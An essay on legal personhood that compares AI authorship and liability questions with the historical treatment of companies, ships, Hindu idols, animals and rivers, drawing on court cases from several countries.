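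The Indian clause resembles an older British one. Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats as the author whoever made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation, and protection lasts 50 years from the year of making. Parliament therefore accepted in 1988 that a work might have no human author, the kind of work Thaler spent years trying to get American officials to register, but it still gave the copyright to a person.

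Courts have hardly tested the rule. In a 2006 dispute over an arcade pool game, the High Court held that the programmer, not the player, was the author of the images on the screen. The judge, David Kitchin, later wrote the Supreme Court's DABUS judgment. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government leaned towards abolishing the protection unless respondents could show that it was beneficial. Abolition would let anybody copy such works, but it would not make the machine an author.

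Chinese courts can also credit a human as the author, but they have no clause for computer-generated works and instead ask whether the user's own choices show in the result. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a picture of a young woman that a man surnamed Li had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion and that a blogger had used without permission. The court held that the model could not be an author because it is not one of the three kinds of civil subject that Chinese law recognises. It credited Li because it regarded his choice and adjustment of prompts and settings as intellectual effort, and it awarded him 500 yuan.

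Later Chinese rulings have differed. In 2025 a court in Changshu protected a picture whose maker had reworked the prompts and edited the result, while one in neighbouring Zhangjiagang refused protection for pictures of children's chairs because it could not find enough of the user's own creative choices in them. The Beijing Internet Court itself later rejected a user's claim because he could not produce records of how he had made his picture. All these disputes were about whether the user had contributed enough to receive copyright protection, so nobody needed to argue that the AI was the author.

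### How much a prompt counts for in the United States

The US Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments on AI, about half of them on whether AI-generated work can be copyrighted. Its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that existing law is adequate. Human authors who use AI as an aid can still get copyright protection for their work, but purely AI-generated material gets none. The report also finds that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to count as its author, at least with the technology then generally available.

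Jason Allen is challenging that last conclusion in a federal court in Colorado. He used the image generator Midjourney in 2022 to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a state art competition. He says he revised his prompts at least 624 times before altering the result in Photoshop and enlarging it. The Office offered to register his alterations if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had generated. He declined, and the Office refused to register the work.

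The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026) compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts, but does not become the painter by doing so. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and the government argues that Allen's prompts were only ideas. As evidence, it cites a three-word prompt for a green owl-shaped pitcher that produced twelve quite different pitchers. Allen replies that photographers also depend on luck and still own their photographs, and that at least some of the picture reflects his decisions. The government answers that luck does not disqualify a work, but that a photographer owns only the elements he or she contributed.

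That argument depends on how Midjourney worked in 2022, when a user could only accept a whole image or try again. A footnote in the brief excludes models released since early 2025, which can edit an image step by step on plain-English instructions. A user who moves a lamp, changes a face and darkens the sky this way is making the sort of decisions for which courts have credited photographers. A government win against Allen would therefore leave open whether users of the newer models can claim copyright. Allen moved for judgment in August 2025, according to the *Allen v Perlmutter* page kept by the Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind Thaler's test cases. Faegre Drinker described the case as still pending on 28 May 2026.

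### Works with no human contribution

Allen wants to be credited as the author himself, as nearly everybody who makes pictures with AI does, whereas Thaler wants the credit to go to his AI. The law can often give the credit to Allen or people like him. The Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and a year later the government put the number made using AI in the thousands. A Wolters Kluwer comment on *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the practical effect of the human-author rule will "be thin" for this reason. As with patents, applicants who can name themselves have little reason to fight for the right to name the AI.

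This works less well when no human contribution can be found. Suppose a shop tells an AI agent to keep its website supplied with illustrations, and the agent picks the subjects and publishes thousands of pictures a month. Under the Copyright Office's approach, nobody would own the copyright, so a competitor could copy them all. A Chinese court would probably ask the shop for proof of its creative choices and find none. Under the British rule, the shop would most likely be the author, since it made the arrangements for creating the pictures. In India, the Registrar credited Thaler for designing, training and feeding the system. Here the developer did most of that, so the same reasoning would lead to a dispute between the developer and the shop.

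In the United States, such a shop would have a grievance, and more businesses will share it as agents take over more of this work. A rule that named the agent as author would not help them, because the agent could neither own the copyright nor sign it over. A clause like the British one, which gives the copyright directly to a person, would help them more. They could also claim the pictures as their own work and hope that nobody checks, since copyright needs no registration and the Office relies largely on what applicants tell it. The claim would face a serious test only if a business sued a copyist, who would have a strong reason to prove that no human made the pictures.

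So the lack of a human author does create pressure to change the law, but only to let people and companies own the work. Many lawmakers may resist even that. The Copyright Office advised against new legislation after hearing concerns that a flood of machine output would weaken the incentive for humans to create, and the British government was leaning towards less protection. Pressure to credit the AI system has to come from someone who wants that credit for its own sake. Thaler, who could have sought registration in India by correcting a form, is so far almost the only litigant who does.

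## How companies, ships and idols became legal persons

When India's Registrar of Copyrights turned down Thaler's form, he also rejected a comparison between DABUS and two kinds of non-human person that Indian law accepts, companies and Hindu idols. The comparison is natural, because long before computers, courts and legislatures gave legal standing to things that could not think, to solve ordinary problems of debt, property and punishment.

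The American philosopher John Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, concluded from the history of companies, churches and trade unions that "person" in law "signifies what law makes it signify". Following the historian F. W. Maitland, he treated a legal person as a unit that bears rights and duties. He compared "person" with "dry" in "dry wine", which nobody takes to mean that the wine resembles a dry solid. He thought lawyers were wrong to look for an inner quality, such as a soul or a will, and then ask whether a company had it. He preferred to ask what would change if the law gave a thing rights and duties. A company would act differently, but a tree would not.

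Dewey's best evidence is that people had used the same theory for opposite ends. In the thirteenth century Pope Innocent IV promoted the idea that a corporate body is a fiction. On this view a cathedral chapter had no body or will, so the Church could not excommunicate it and had to excommunicate every member instead. Centuries later the same idea helped American companies escape obligations that the law enforced against individuals. Some people called trade unions real persons to hold them liable, and others to raise their standing. In the *Taff Vale* case of 1901 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let a railway company sue a union in the union's own name for losses from a strike, and in 1906 Parliament protected unions from most such claims.

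If Dewey is right, lawmakers can recognise a new kind of person without a theory of mind. His argument doesn't explain when they do so, which depends on who wants the change and what they need it for.

### From royal charters to company registers

An English company once needed its own royal charter or Act of Parliament. Dewey links this requirement to the rise of the national state, whose rulers saw guilds and religious congregations as rivals and treated them as conspiracies unless they had permission to exist. Early business corporations were few, and most were huge trading companies with monopolies, so lawmakers restricted them closely. According to the historians Lamoreaux and Novak, people formed corporations so that a group could hold property and go to court under one name. A partnership could do neither easily, since a lawsuit had to name the partners and one partner's death could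 end the business.

New York stopped requiring case-by-case charters for many manufacturers in March 1811. Trade restrictions had cut off British goods, and the state wanted factories to make replacements. Five or more people could now file a certificate to form a company that made textiles, glass, metal goods or certain other products. The law capped each company's capital at $100,000 and its life at 20 years.

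Britain introduced general company registration in 1844, mainly because of fraud. A parliamentary committee under William Gladstone had investigated promoters who set up sham companies, collected money and disappeared. The Joint Stock Companies Act required larger companies to register and publish details of who ran them, and gave them legal personality in return. Members still had to pay the company's debts if the company could not.

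Parliament added limited liability in 1855. Robert Slaney, a member of Parliament, had campaigned to let people of modest means invest their savings without risking ruin, and the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, took up the cause. Critics feared that speculators would leave creditors with their losses, and companies that took the protection had to put "Limited" in their names as a warning. Before 1855, British law had for eleven years registered companies as legal persons without limiting their owners' liability. A legislature could likewise register AI systems without limiting their owners' liability.

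The House of Lords showed how strongly incorporation protected a company's owners in *Salomon v. Salomon* (decided November 1896, reported 1897). Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, had turned his business into a company. The law required seven shareholders, so he took 20,001 shares and his wife and five children took one each. The company also owed him £10,000, secured on its assets. When it failed, its ordinary creditors got nothing, and the liquidator tried to make Salomon pay. The trial judge called the company Salomon's agent, which would have made him, as principal, liable for its debts. The Lords unanimously disagreed, holding that the company was a separate person even though he owned almost all of it, and that he could collect on his secured loan ahead of the other creditors.

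A company's creditors can gain from the arrangement too. The American jurist Ernst Freund argued in 1897 that the corporate form protects a business's property from outsiders and from insiders who defect, as *Ernst Freund as Precursor of the Rational Study of Corporate Law* recounts. An investor who quarrels with the others can't take a share of the machinery, and the investor's private creditors can't seize it. A supplier who lends to the company therefore knows which assets back the loan.

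### Constitutional rights for American companies

American companies first had to settle whether they could use the federal courts, which hear disputes between citizens of different states. In *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), the bank sued Georgia officials who had taken silver from its Savannah branch to collect a state tax. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a company was not a citizen, but he let the case go ahead because the court could consider the citizenship of the bank's members, who came from a different state than the officials.

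This rule became awkward as shareholding spread, because one shareholder from the opponent's state could keep a case out of federal court. When a New Yorker named Letson sued a South Carolina railroad over a building contract, the railroad replied that some of the people behind it were New Yorkers too. In 1844 the Supreme Court treated the company as a citizen of the state that had chartered it, and Letson won. About ten years later the justices replaced this explanation with a fixed presumption that all of a company's shareholders come from the chartering state. The result stayed the same, much as one would expect from Dewey's account.

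The most famous step came in a tax dispute, the U.S. Supreme Court case *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company* (1886). California counties had sued the Southern Pacific and other railroads for unpaid taxes. The railroads argued that California taxed their mortgaged property more harshly than that of individuals, and that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment. The amendment, adopted in 1868 mainly to protect formerly enslaved people, forbids a state to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. According to the report of the case, Chief Justice Morrison Waite said before argument that the Court did not wish to hear whether the clause applied to companies, and added, "We are all of opinion that it does."

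The Court then decided the case under California law, which allowed only local officials to assess the railroads' fences. A state board had included the fences in its valuation, and nobody could separate their value from the rest, so the whole tax was invalid. The Court did not decide the constitutional question of whether California had treated the railroads unequally, gave no reasons for calling companies persons, and did not consider speech, religion or any other right. The statement that the railroads "are persons" heads the published report because the Court's reporter put it in the syllabus, a summary that is not part of the opinion. Karlan writes in *Me, Inc* that the Court "casually affirmed" the point.

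Later judges still relied on Waite's remark. In *Beckwith* (1889), the U.S. Supreme Court cited *Santa Clara* as authority that companies are persons under both the equal protection and due process clauses. The railroad lost anyway and had to pay double the value of livestock killed where it had failed to put up a fence. A passing remark had become a precedent within three years, which is a reason to take some notice of asides about AI, such as the comparison in *Bartz v. Anthropic* between training Claude and human learning. However, Waite spoke for a unanimous Supreme Court on a point the parties had briefed, whereas *Bartz* was the order of a single trial judge.

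In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), a nonprofit company wanted to distribute a film hostile to Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries, when federal law barred companies from paying for such broadcasts. Five of the nine justices struck down the ban. Their main argument was that the government may not suppress political speech because of who is speaking, and they described companies as associations of citizens, although the case is often described as giving companies free speech because they are people. *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations* reports the common criticism that the Court's recent rulings for companies relied on corporate personhood. The criticism fits *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) better, because the Court held there that "person" in a federal religious freedom statute covered a chain of craft stores, which gained an exemption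 from a rule on birth control coverage.

Lamoreaux and Novak stress that companies have never had all the rights of individuals. In 1906, for example, the Supreme Court refused companies the privilege against self-incrimination. When judges did give companies a right, they usually justified it as protecting the people who owned or ran them.

### Punishing the company

In the eighteenth century, William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* were the standard guide to English law, wrote that a corporation could not commit a crime, though its members could. English judges allowed some prosecutions of railway companies in the 1840s, and American state courts later went further. In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court held that companies could be convicted of federal crimes that require intent.

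The railroad's published price for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers secretly agreed to 18 cents and refunded the difference to keep the Detroit buyer from shipping by water. The Elkins Act of 1903 made railroads criminally liable for such rebates and attributed to them whatever their employees did within the scope of their jobs. A jury convicted both the company and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy. The court fined Pomeroy $1,000 on each of six counts and the company $18,000 on each, or $108,000 in all.

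The railroad objected that the fine punished innocent shareholders. It also argued that no board could lawfully authorise a crime, so no crime could be the company's own. The Court answered that companies already had to pay damages for wrongs that employees committed in the course of their work, even against express orders, and that criminal liability went "only a step farther". It added that laws against rebates had failed while only individuals faced punishment, because the companies kept the benefit. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, had reported this problem more than once, and the Court thought its reports had helped bring about the Elkins Act.

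Prosecutors could always charge men like Pomeroy, so the accountability gap was only partial. But punishing a manager left the profit with the railroad, and the ruling let prosecutors reach that profit. The justices limited the ruling, accepting that a company cannot commit some crimes. Their reasoning also depended on there being people inside the company. Because a company "can only act through its agents and officers", the Court attributed those people's knowledge and intent to the company.

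### Suing the ship

If a ship rams another vessel in a port where nobody knows the ship's owner, maritime law allows an action *in rem*, a lawsuit against a thing. A court officer arrests the ship, and if no owner comes forward to satisfy the claim, the court can sell it and pay the claimant from the proceeds. Governments have used a similar procedure against smugglers. In a treatise quoted in *United States v. Ten Cases*, Benedict explains that in many such cases the courts can reach only the vessels and goods.

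American judges sometimes spoke as if a ship itself had done wrong. In August 1822 a US Navy vessel captured the *Palmyra*, an armed brig with a Spanish privateer's commission, and the government asked a court to confiscate it for piratical attacks on American ships. Its defenders argued that no court had convicted anyone of the attacks. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defence in *The Palmyra* (1827) because in such proceedings "the thing is here primarily considered as the offender", and the case against the ship did not depend on any case against a person. The ship was still released, because the justices were divided on the facts and this left the lower court's acquittal standing.

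The owners of the brig *Malek Adhel* were less lucky. It left New York on 30 June 1840 on a trading voyage to Guaymas, Mexico, under Captain Joseph Nunez. Nunez chased and fired on passing ships for reasons his crew could not understand. He took 20 dollars from a Portuguese vessel as payment for the shot he had fired at it, along with a dog and a jar of sweetmeats. The US Navy seized the brig in Brazil and sent it to Baltimore for trial. The government admitted that the owners had neither planned nor authorised any of this.

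In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the confiscation of the ship even though its owners were innocent, because the piracy statute made no exception for innocent owners. It let them keep the cargo. The Court explained that courts treated the vessel as the offender "from the necessity of the case", because there was no other adequate way to suppress such wrongs or compensate victims. It quoted an earlier judgment by Marshall, who conceded that lifeless matter cannot commit an offence but wrote that the crew sets a ship in motion under the master's direction, and so "the vessel acts and speaks by the master".

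The owners in this case were not hard to find, since they came to court to claim their property. The procedure works partly because arresting something valuable gives its owner a reason to appear.

Ships are the weakest precedent for personhood. A ship cannot own property, make a contract or bring a lawsuit. A claimant can name it as a defendant, but that puts it in much the same position as the casks of wine that have been defendants in American courts. English judges no longer treat the ship as the wrongdoer. In the *Indian Grace* litigation, the House of Lords held in 1997 that the owners are the real defendants to an action *in rem* (a claim brought against the ship itself). The procedure works equally well with the owners as defendants, so it never depended on the ship being a person.

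### The idol and its guardian

In India, a Hindu who endowed a shrine wanted the money to support worship long after his death, but his heirs might be tempted to treat it as their own. The courts solved this problem by regarding the idol as the owner. *Administrator-general Of Bengal And Another v. Balkissen Misser And Others* cites rulings from 1904 to 1911 on lawsuits to recover an idol's land. The idol's human guardian, the *shebait*, could bring such a suit, and the judge thought it could also be brought in the idol's own name.

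The best-known ruling came from the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for India. *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925) concerned an idol that a wealthy Calcutta man had installed in his house before he died in 1846. His three grandsons took yearly turns conducting the worship. When Pramatha's turn came in 1917, he wanted to move the idol to his own house, as he had done before. His brother Pradyumna objected, relying on an 1888 deed in which their father dedicated a building to the idol and forbade the idol's removal. In the lower court, a lawyer argued that the idols were the father's personal property and, when pressed, said the father could have thrown them into the river.

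The Privy Council rejected this. It held that, under firmly established doctrine, a Hindu idol is a "juristic entity" that can sue and be sued. The idol's guardian manages its affairs with powers like those of the manager of an infant heir's estate. The father's deed had given the idol a building but had not given anyone the idol itself. The idol's own "will" about its location, expressed through its guardian, therefore had to prevail, as long as the guardian conducted the worship properly.

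The brothers were all guardians, and each was arguing for himself. The judges pointed out that nobody was representing the idol, whose interests the result could affect. They sent the case back to Calcutta and advised the court to appoint a disinterested "next friend", a person who conducts a lawsuit for somebody who cannot. They also wanted the women of the family brought into the case, since they had a right to take part in the worship but no share in managing it.

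Indian courts still recognise idols as legal persons. In 2019 the Supreme Court decided the long dispute over a religious site at Ayodhya in favour of the deity Ram, who had sued through a next friend. In the same judgment it declined to recognise the land itself as a legal person.

An idol passes Dewey's test only if the test includes the behavior of the people around it. Having rights doesn't change what the statue does, but it does mean that heirs have to leave the endowment alone and the guardian has to use it for worship.

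### What the claimants needed

Most of these changes began with somebody who had a good claim and no convenient way to enforce it. Letson wanted payment from a railroad with shareholders in several states. The victims of a collision at sea might never find the shipowner, and prosecutors could fine a traffic manager without reducing the railroad's profits. In the idol cases, the idol's side had the claim and needed somebody who could sue for its land. Limited liability and constitutional rights, by contrast, arose because investors and companies wanted them, partly to protect themselves from creditors and tax collectors.

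There were also assets worth suing for. The brig, the endowment and the railroad's funds all existed before any court discussed who should answer for them, and recognising the entity helped to settle who could reach them. A human being always acted for the entity, whether as company officer, ship's master or *shebait*. Hardly anyone had to argue that the entity deserved its status, although the Privy Council came close to doing so when it referred to the sanctity of the idol.

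### Whether the comparison extends to AI

An AI agent may have no human in that role. Chesterman rejects the company analogy because companies are groups of humans whose decisions can eventually be traced to managers and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. In New York Central, the Court could call the railroad guilty because its managers knew what they were doing. If an AI agent had offered the sugar rebate and no manager had known, there would have been no human knowledge or intent to attribute to the railroad. The constitutional cases apply even less well to AI, because an AI system has no members whose rights a court could protect by protecting the system.

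Chesterman also fears that people would use an artificial person to avoid liability, a problem Salomon's creditors faced with an ordinary company. Chesterman would rather make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require money to be set aside to compensate for harm. If a special structure were needed, he would put AI systems inside companies, under existing limited liability rules.

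*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, no responsible person can be found. Its developers may be just as hard to identify, since it may be built on open-source code from contributors around the world. Maritime law faced a similar problem with absent shipowners and made the ship itself liable, without supposing that it was conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize the AI agent's working capital or "arrest" its core software. They add that the agent would need a fixed identity that claimants could find, through a public register or a cryptographic address.

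This answers part of Chesterman's objection, because it shows that the law can provide a remedy without first finding a human at fault. The owners of the *Malek Adhel* were innocent and still lost their ship. But the ship cases do not show that a thing can act without humans, since Marshall's explanation relied on the master and crew. Ships also differ from software in practice. A ship is in one harbour at a time and can be sold, whereas software can run in many copies, and a court that arrested one copy might neither stop the others nor find a buyer for it. The agent's money is a better target, if it has any and a court can reach it.

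Even then, seizing the money does not require making the agent a person. Courts condemned ships and casks without letting them own property or sue, and a statute could allow claims against an abandoned agent's account in the same way. Legal personality would add something only if the agent itself had to hold the money, keep it separate from everyone else's and defend it in court. Idols are the closest precedent for that, and every idol has a guardian. A legislature that copied the arrangement would have to find a human willing to be the guardian, whom injured people could sue for doing the job badly.

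## Animals and rivers in court

Nobody in the idol cases had to prove that an idol could think, but animal advocates have tried to win legal status using decades of research on how chimpanzees and elephants think. Their lawsuits are the clearest test of whether evidence of autonomy persuades judges. American judges have rejected every such case that has reached a final decision. In the same period, New Zealand and Colombia gave legal standing to rivers, which have no autonomy.

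### Why the advocates chose habeas corpus

Habeas corpus is a court order that requires a jailer to bring a prisoner before a judge and justify the detention. If the jailer cannot justify it, the judge frees the prisoner. The order can be used against private captors as well as governments, and someone else can apply for it on the prisoner's behalf.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American nonprofit that wants courts to recognise some animals as legal persons, has brought habeas cases since 2013. In *Rights Group to Michigan's Highest Court* (2025), the group explains that habeas corpus belongs to the common law, which judges make and which should evolve with society's norms, so a judge could extend it to a chimpanzee without waiting for a legislature. The group claimed only one right, bodily liberty, for species whose minds scientists had studied closely. It did not accuse owners of breaking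 cruelty laws or ask for better cages.

Judges noticed a drawback to using habeas corpus. It normally ends in release, but releasing an elephant in the Bronx was not a realistic option. The group could only ask for a move to a sanctuary, where the elephant would still be confined, though in a larger enclosure.

### Tommy and the argument from duties

Tommy was a chimpanzee who lived in a small cage on a used trailer lot in Gloversville, New York. *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (Fahey, 2026) recounts his case from the viewpoint of a former judge of the state's highest court. The petition on Tommy's behalf included primatologists' statements on how chimpanzees resemble humans in brain development, communication and autonomy. The trial judge refused it, ruling that a chimpanzee is not a "person".

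An appeal court in Albany agreed in December 2014 and gave a reason that later courts have repeated. It wrote that chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties" or be held legally accountable for their actions, so it would be inappropriate to give them legal rights. The court treated rights as part of a bargain between individuals and society, in which those who cannot take on duties have no claim to rights. It conceded that some humans cannot bear duties either, but replied that humans collectively can.

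The state's highest court declined to hear the case in 2018. Judge Fahey agreed but wrote that nobody would object to a habeas petition for an infant or a parent with dementia, even though neither can bear duties.

### Happy the elephant

Happy, an Asian elephant captured as a calf, had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years when her case reached the same court. The zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant because the two were hostile to each other.

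Happy's experts included Joyce Poole, who had studied elephants in the field for more than 40 years. Poole defined autonomy as self-determined behaviour that comes from an internal cognitive process, not from reflex. She described elephants that help the injured to stand, feed others that cannot use their trunks, and guard the bodies of their dead. The zoo's witnesses spoke about Happy's care and the stress of moving her, but did not rebut the account of elephant minds. The trial judge found that Happy was "an intelligent, autonomous being" who might be entitled to liberty, but dismissed the petition, with regret, because the earlier appeal rulings were binding.

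In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of a habeas corpus petition for an elephant by five votes to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent but held that this did not entitle them to habeas corpus, which protects humans "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law". It also held that animals cannot bear legal duties, individually or collectively. It rejected the comparison with companies, since humans act through companies and companies bear duties in exchange for their rights. Even a company cannot use habeas corpus, because nobody can hold it in custody.

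The majority also gave heavy weight to consequences. It feared harm to farming, medical research and pet ownership, and expected a flood of petitions with no standard for deciding which species qualified.

### The dissenters' answer

Judge Rowan Wilson thought the majority had confused the power to confer rights with the ability to hold them. Following the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, he reasoned that one party has a right when another owes it a duty. On this view, because federal law forbids people to capture bald eagles, eagles have a right not to be captured, even though they owe no duties in return. Alexander and colleagues, however, class protected animals as objects, so part of the disagreement is over what counts as a right.

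Wilson also questioned the claim that humans qualify as a group. He wrote that under social contract theory, some members of a species cannot bind the others without their consent. He also doubted that animals bear no responsibilities, citing dogs that guard livestock and dolphins that the US Navy trains to protect sailors.

His main evidence was historical. In 1772 an English court used habeas corpus to free James Sommersett, an enslaved man held on a ship bound for Jamaica. In 1860 New York's highest court upheld the release of eight people whom Juliet Lemmon had brought into the state as slaves. Judges heard their petitions even though slave law treated them as property. Wives and children used the same procedure when they had few rights of their own. The majority called the comparison "odious". Both dissenters replied that they were only showing that the procedure had never depended on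 full legal status, not equating anybody with an elephant.

Judge Jenny Rivera, who would have ordered Happy's transfer, called the majority's reasoning circular because it explained why humans have the right by pointing out that they are human.

The dissenters had the better argument about whether rights depend on the capacity to bear duties. Infants have rights but cannot bear duties, and replying that they belong to a species that can makes rights depend on species instead. The majority was stronger on where to draw the line. Wilson would have weighed the value of each confinement against its harm, and neither dissenter gave a convincing reason why that test would cover elephants but not pigs.

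### Colorado, Michigan and Hawaii

The next refusal, in January 2025, concerned five elderly elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. Seven biologists supporting the petition reported that elephants have nearly as many cortical neurons as humans and use up to 47 types of call and more than 300 gestures and postures. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), all six participating justices of the Colorado Supreme Court ruled against the elephants. Colorado defines the right to habeas corpus by statute and gives it to "any person", which the court read as any human being. The petitioners therefore could not rely on judge-made law, as they had planned. The justices added that even under the common law they would not have made the right depend on an "autonomous capacity test".

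In October 2025, a Michigan appeals court rejected a case brought on behalf of seven chimpanzees. It refused to make an exception for "intelligent" animals because doing so would have "no natural stopping point", according to the Daily Press' *Court* (2025). On 17 July 2026, the state's highest court declined to review that ruling in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented. She described Bruno, a caged laboratory chimpanzee who had learned some sign language and who signed "KEY OUT" when a researcher asked for his name. Welch objected that the lower court had relied on an eighteenth-century jurist's reading of Genesis, and that its version of the social contract would exclude humans too young or too ill to make decisions. The Nonhuman Rights Project asked the highest court to reconsider in August.

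Hawaii could still produce a different result. Its intermediate appeals court ruled on 28 January 2026 against Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. *Are elephants people?* (Aloha State Daily, 2026) explains that the main question was whether "person" always means a human. The state's Supreme Court agreed in June to take the case and heard argument on 9 November (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*). News coverage up to 12 November reported no ruling. A win would be the first of its kind in the United States, but it would not by itself move the elephants, because their lawyers ask only for a hearing on whether the two can go free.

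The run of losses is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because one organisation has brought most of these suits, as with Thaler's patent cases, and the judges rely on each other's rulings. Colorado's court quoted New York's, and the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) complains that Hawaii's appeals court relied on Michigan's.

### What courts in Argentina and Ecuador granted

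In December 2014, a federal criminal court wrote in a very short ruling that animals should count as subjects of rights, but it did not order the release of Sandra, an orangutan at the Buenos Aires zoo. Sandra became famous for winning habeas corpus, although the court had not granted it. In a separate lawsuit in October 2015, the city judge Elena Liberatori called Sandra a "non-human person" and ordered the city to give her proper living conditions. Sandra moved to a sanctuary in Florida in 2019, three years after the city decided to close the zoo.

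Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in Mendoza after her companions died, did win her case. In November 2016 Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted habeas corpus, declared Cecilia a non-human subject of rights and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. The two sides had already agreed on the move, so the judge did not order it over either side's objection.

In his dissent, Wilson cited Cecilia's case, a Pakistani ruling that sent an elephant to a sanctuary, and a Colombian ruling in favour of a bear. The Colombian example was out of date, because Colombia's Constitutional Court had ruled against the bear in January 2020.

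A librarian in Ecuador kept Estrellita, a woolly monkey, at home for 18 years until officials seized her in 2019 and put her in a zoo, where she died within weeks. The librarian, unaware of the death, applied for habeas corpus to get her back. In January 2022 the Constitutional Court refused to return the body but held that wild animals have rights of their own under the constitution's protection of nature. It found that both her removal from the wild and the careless seizure had violated Estrellita's rights, and it told the environment ministry and the legislature to write rules for future cases.

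Of the three, only Cecilia won her transfer through habeas corpus. Ecuador's decision has the widest reach because it binds the whole country. The judges there could start from a constitution that already gave rights to nature.

### The monkey selfie

In 2011 a crested macaque in an Indonesian reserve took photographs of itself with the British photographer David Slater's camera, and Slater published them. In 2015 the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals sued him on behalf of the monkey, Naruto, for infringing its copyright.

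In April 2018, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *Naruto v. Slater* by following its own 2004 ruling in a case brought in the name of whales and dolphins against the US Navy's sonar. In that earlier case, the court ruled that the Constitution does not stop an animal from suing, but that Congress must take "the extraordinary step" of plainly authorising animals to sue under the statute in question. The Copyright Act does not mention animals, so Naruto lost.

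The judges therefore never had to ask whether Naruto had made creative choices. By the same rule, an AI system that sued under an ordinary federal statute would lose at the outset, however capable it was, because Congress has not authorized AI systems to sue under those statutes.

### Three rivers

Māori who live along the Whanganui River, on New Zealand's North Island, began petitioning Parliament in the 1870s about their loss of control over it. They spent 24 years in court over ownership of the riverbed before losing in 1962. In March 2017 Parliament settled their claim with a statute that makes the river, from the mountains to the sea, a legal person called Te Awa Tupua, with a legal person's rights, powers, duties and liabilities. Two guardians act in its name, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government. The government transferred its own parts of the riverbed to Te Awa Tupua,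 paid NZ$80 million in redress and put NZ$30 million into a fund for the river's health. Existing private property rights stayed in place.

The arrangement ended an argument over ownership without either side having to admit that the other had owned the river, and the statute did not depend on any theory about whether a river is conscious. The arrangement also matched how the tribes already saw the river. Leibo and colleagues describe how Māori regard it as an ancestor that fulfilled its obligations by sustaining generations of people, who owe it care in return.

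In Colombia, communities on the Atrato River sued the state because illegal gold mining was poisoning the water with mercury. The Constitutional Court ruled in November 2016 that the river has rights to protection, conservation and restoration. It ordered the government to act against the mining and to share guardianship of the river with the communities. The court also found that the state had violated the residents' own rights, and it could have ordered a clean-up on that basis. Giving the river rights added a permanent body to press for compliance after the lawsuit ended.

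The Ganges ruling was made without such preparation and was suspended in less than four months. In March 2017 the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand, relying on the decisions about Hindu idols, declared the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna legal persons and named several officials as their guardians. The state government appealed, asking who would have to pay if the river flooded and how one state could manage a river that crosses several. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July.

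### Why rivers did better than elephants

Autonomy cannot explain why rivers gained legal status and elephants did not, since only the elephants were autonomous. Part of the explanation is that Māori tribes and the Atrato communities had claims of their own, which governments or courts already had reason to satisfy, and giving the rivers legal status was a way to do so. No one with comparable claims backed Happy's case. The Colorado trial judge held that the Nonhuman Rights Project had not shown it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the elephants there.

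The burden on others also differed. New Zealand's statute applied to one river and did not change private rights. A ruling for Happy would have rested on a general principle about autonomous animals, so farmers, zoos and laboratories had reason to worry that courts would apply it to their animals too.

Still, the comparison is uneven, because most of the animal cases come from the United States and none of the three rivers is there. American advocates for nature have also failed. In 2017 a lawyer withdrew a suit in the name of the Colorado River after the state threatened to seek penalties, and in 2020 a federal judge struck down a Toledo measure that gave rights to Lake Erie. But animals have won in Argentina and Ecuador. The country and its constitution seem to predict the outcome better than the kind of entity does, though the cases are too few to be sure.

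### Could an AI system pass the duties test?

The New York judges gave two main reasons for refusing habeas corpus to Happy the elephant. The first was that habeas corpus belongs to humans because they are human, which would mean no AI system could ever qualify. The second was that rights go with the capacity for duties, which would give an AI system a better case than any animal. Unlike an elephant, an AI agent can read a rule written in plain English, change its behavior in response, keep a record of its compliance and, if it controls an account, pay what it owes.

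The judges treated the lack of duties as a reason to refuse rights, but none of them promised rights to whatever could perform duties. The Albany court also required a rights holder to be legally accountable for its actions, which a system with no assets could hardly be. The Michigan judges had in mind somebody who gives up part of a natural liberty in return for society's protection, and an AI system that its developer can retrain or switch off has no such liberty to give up.

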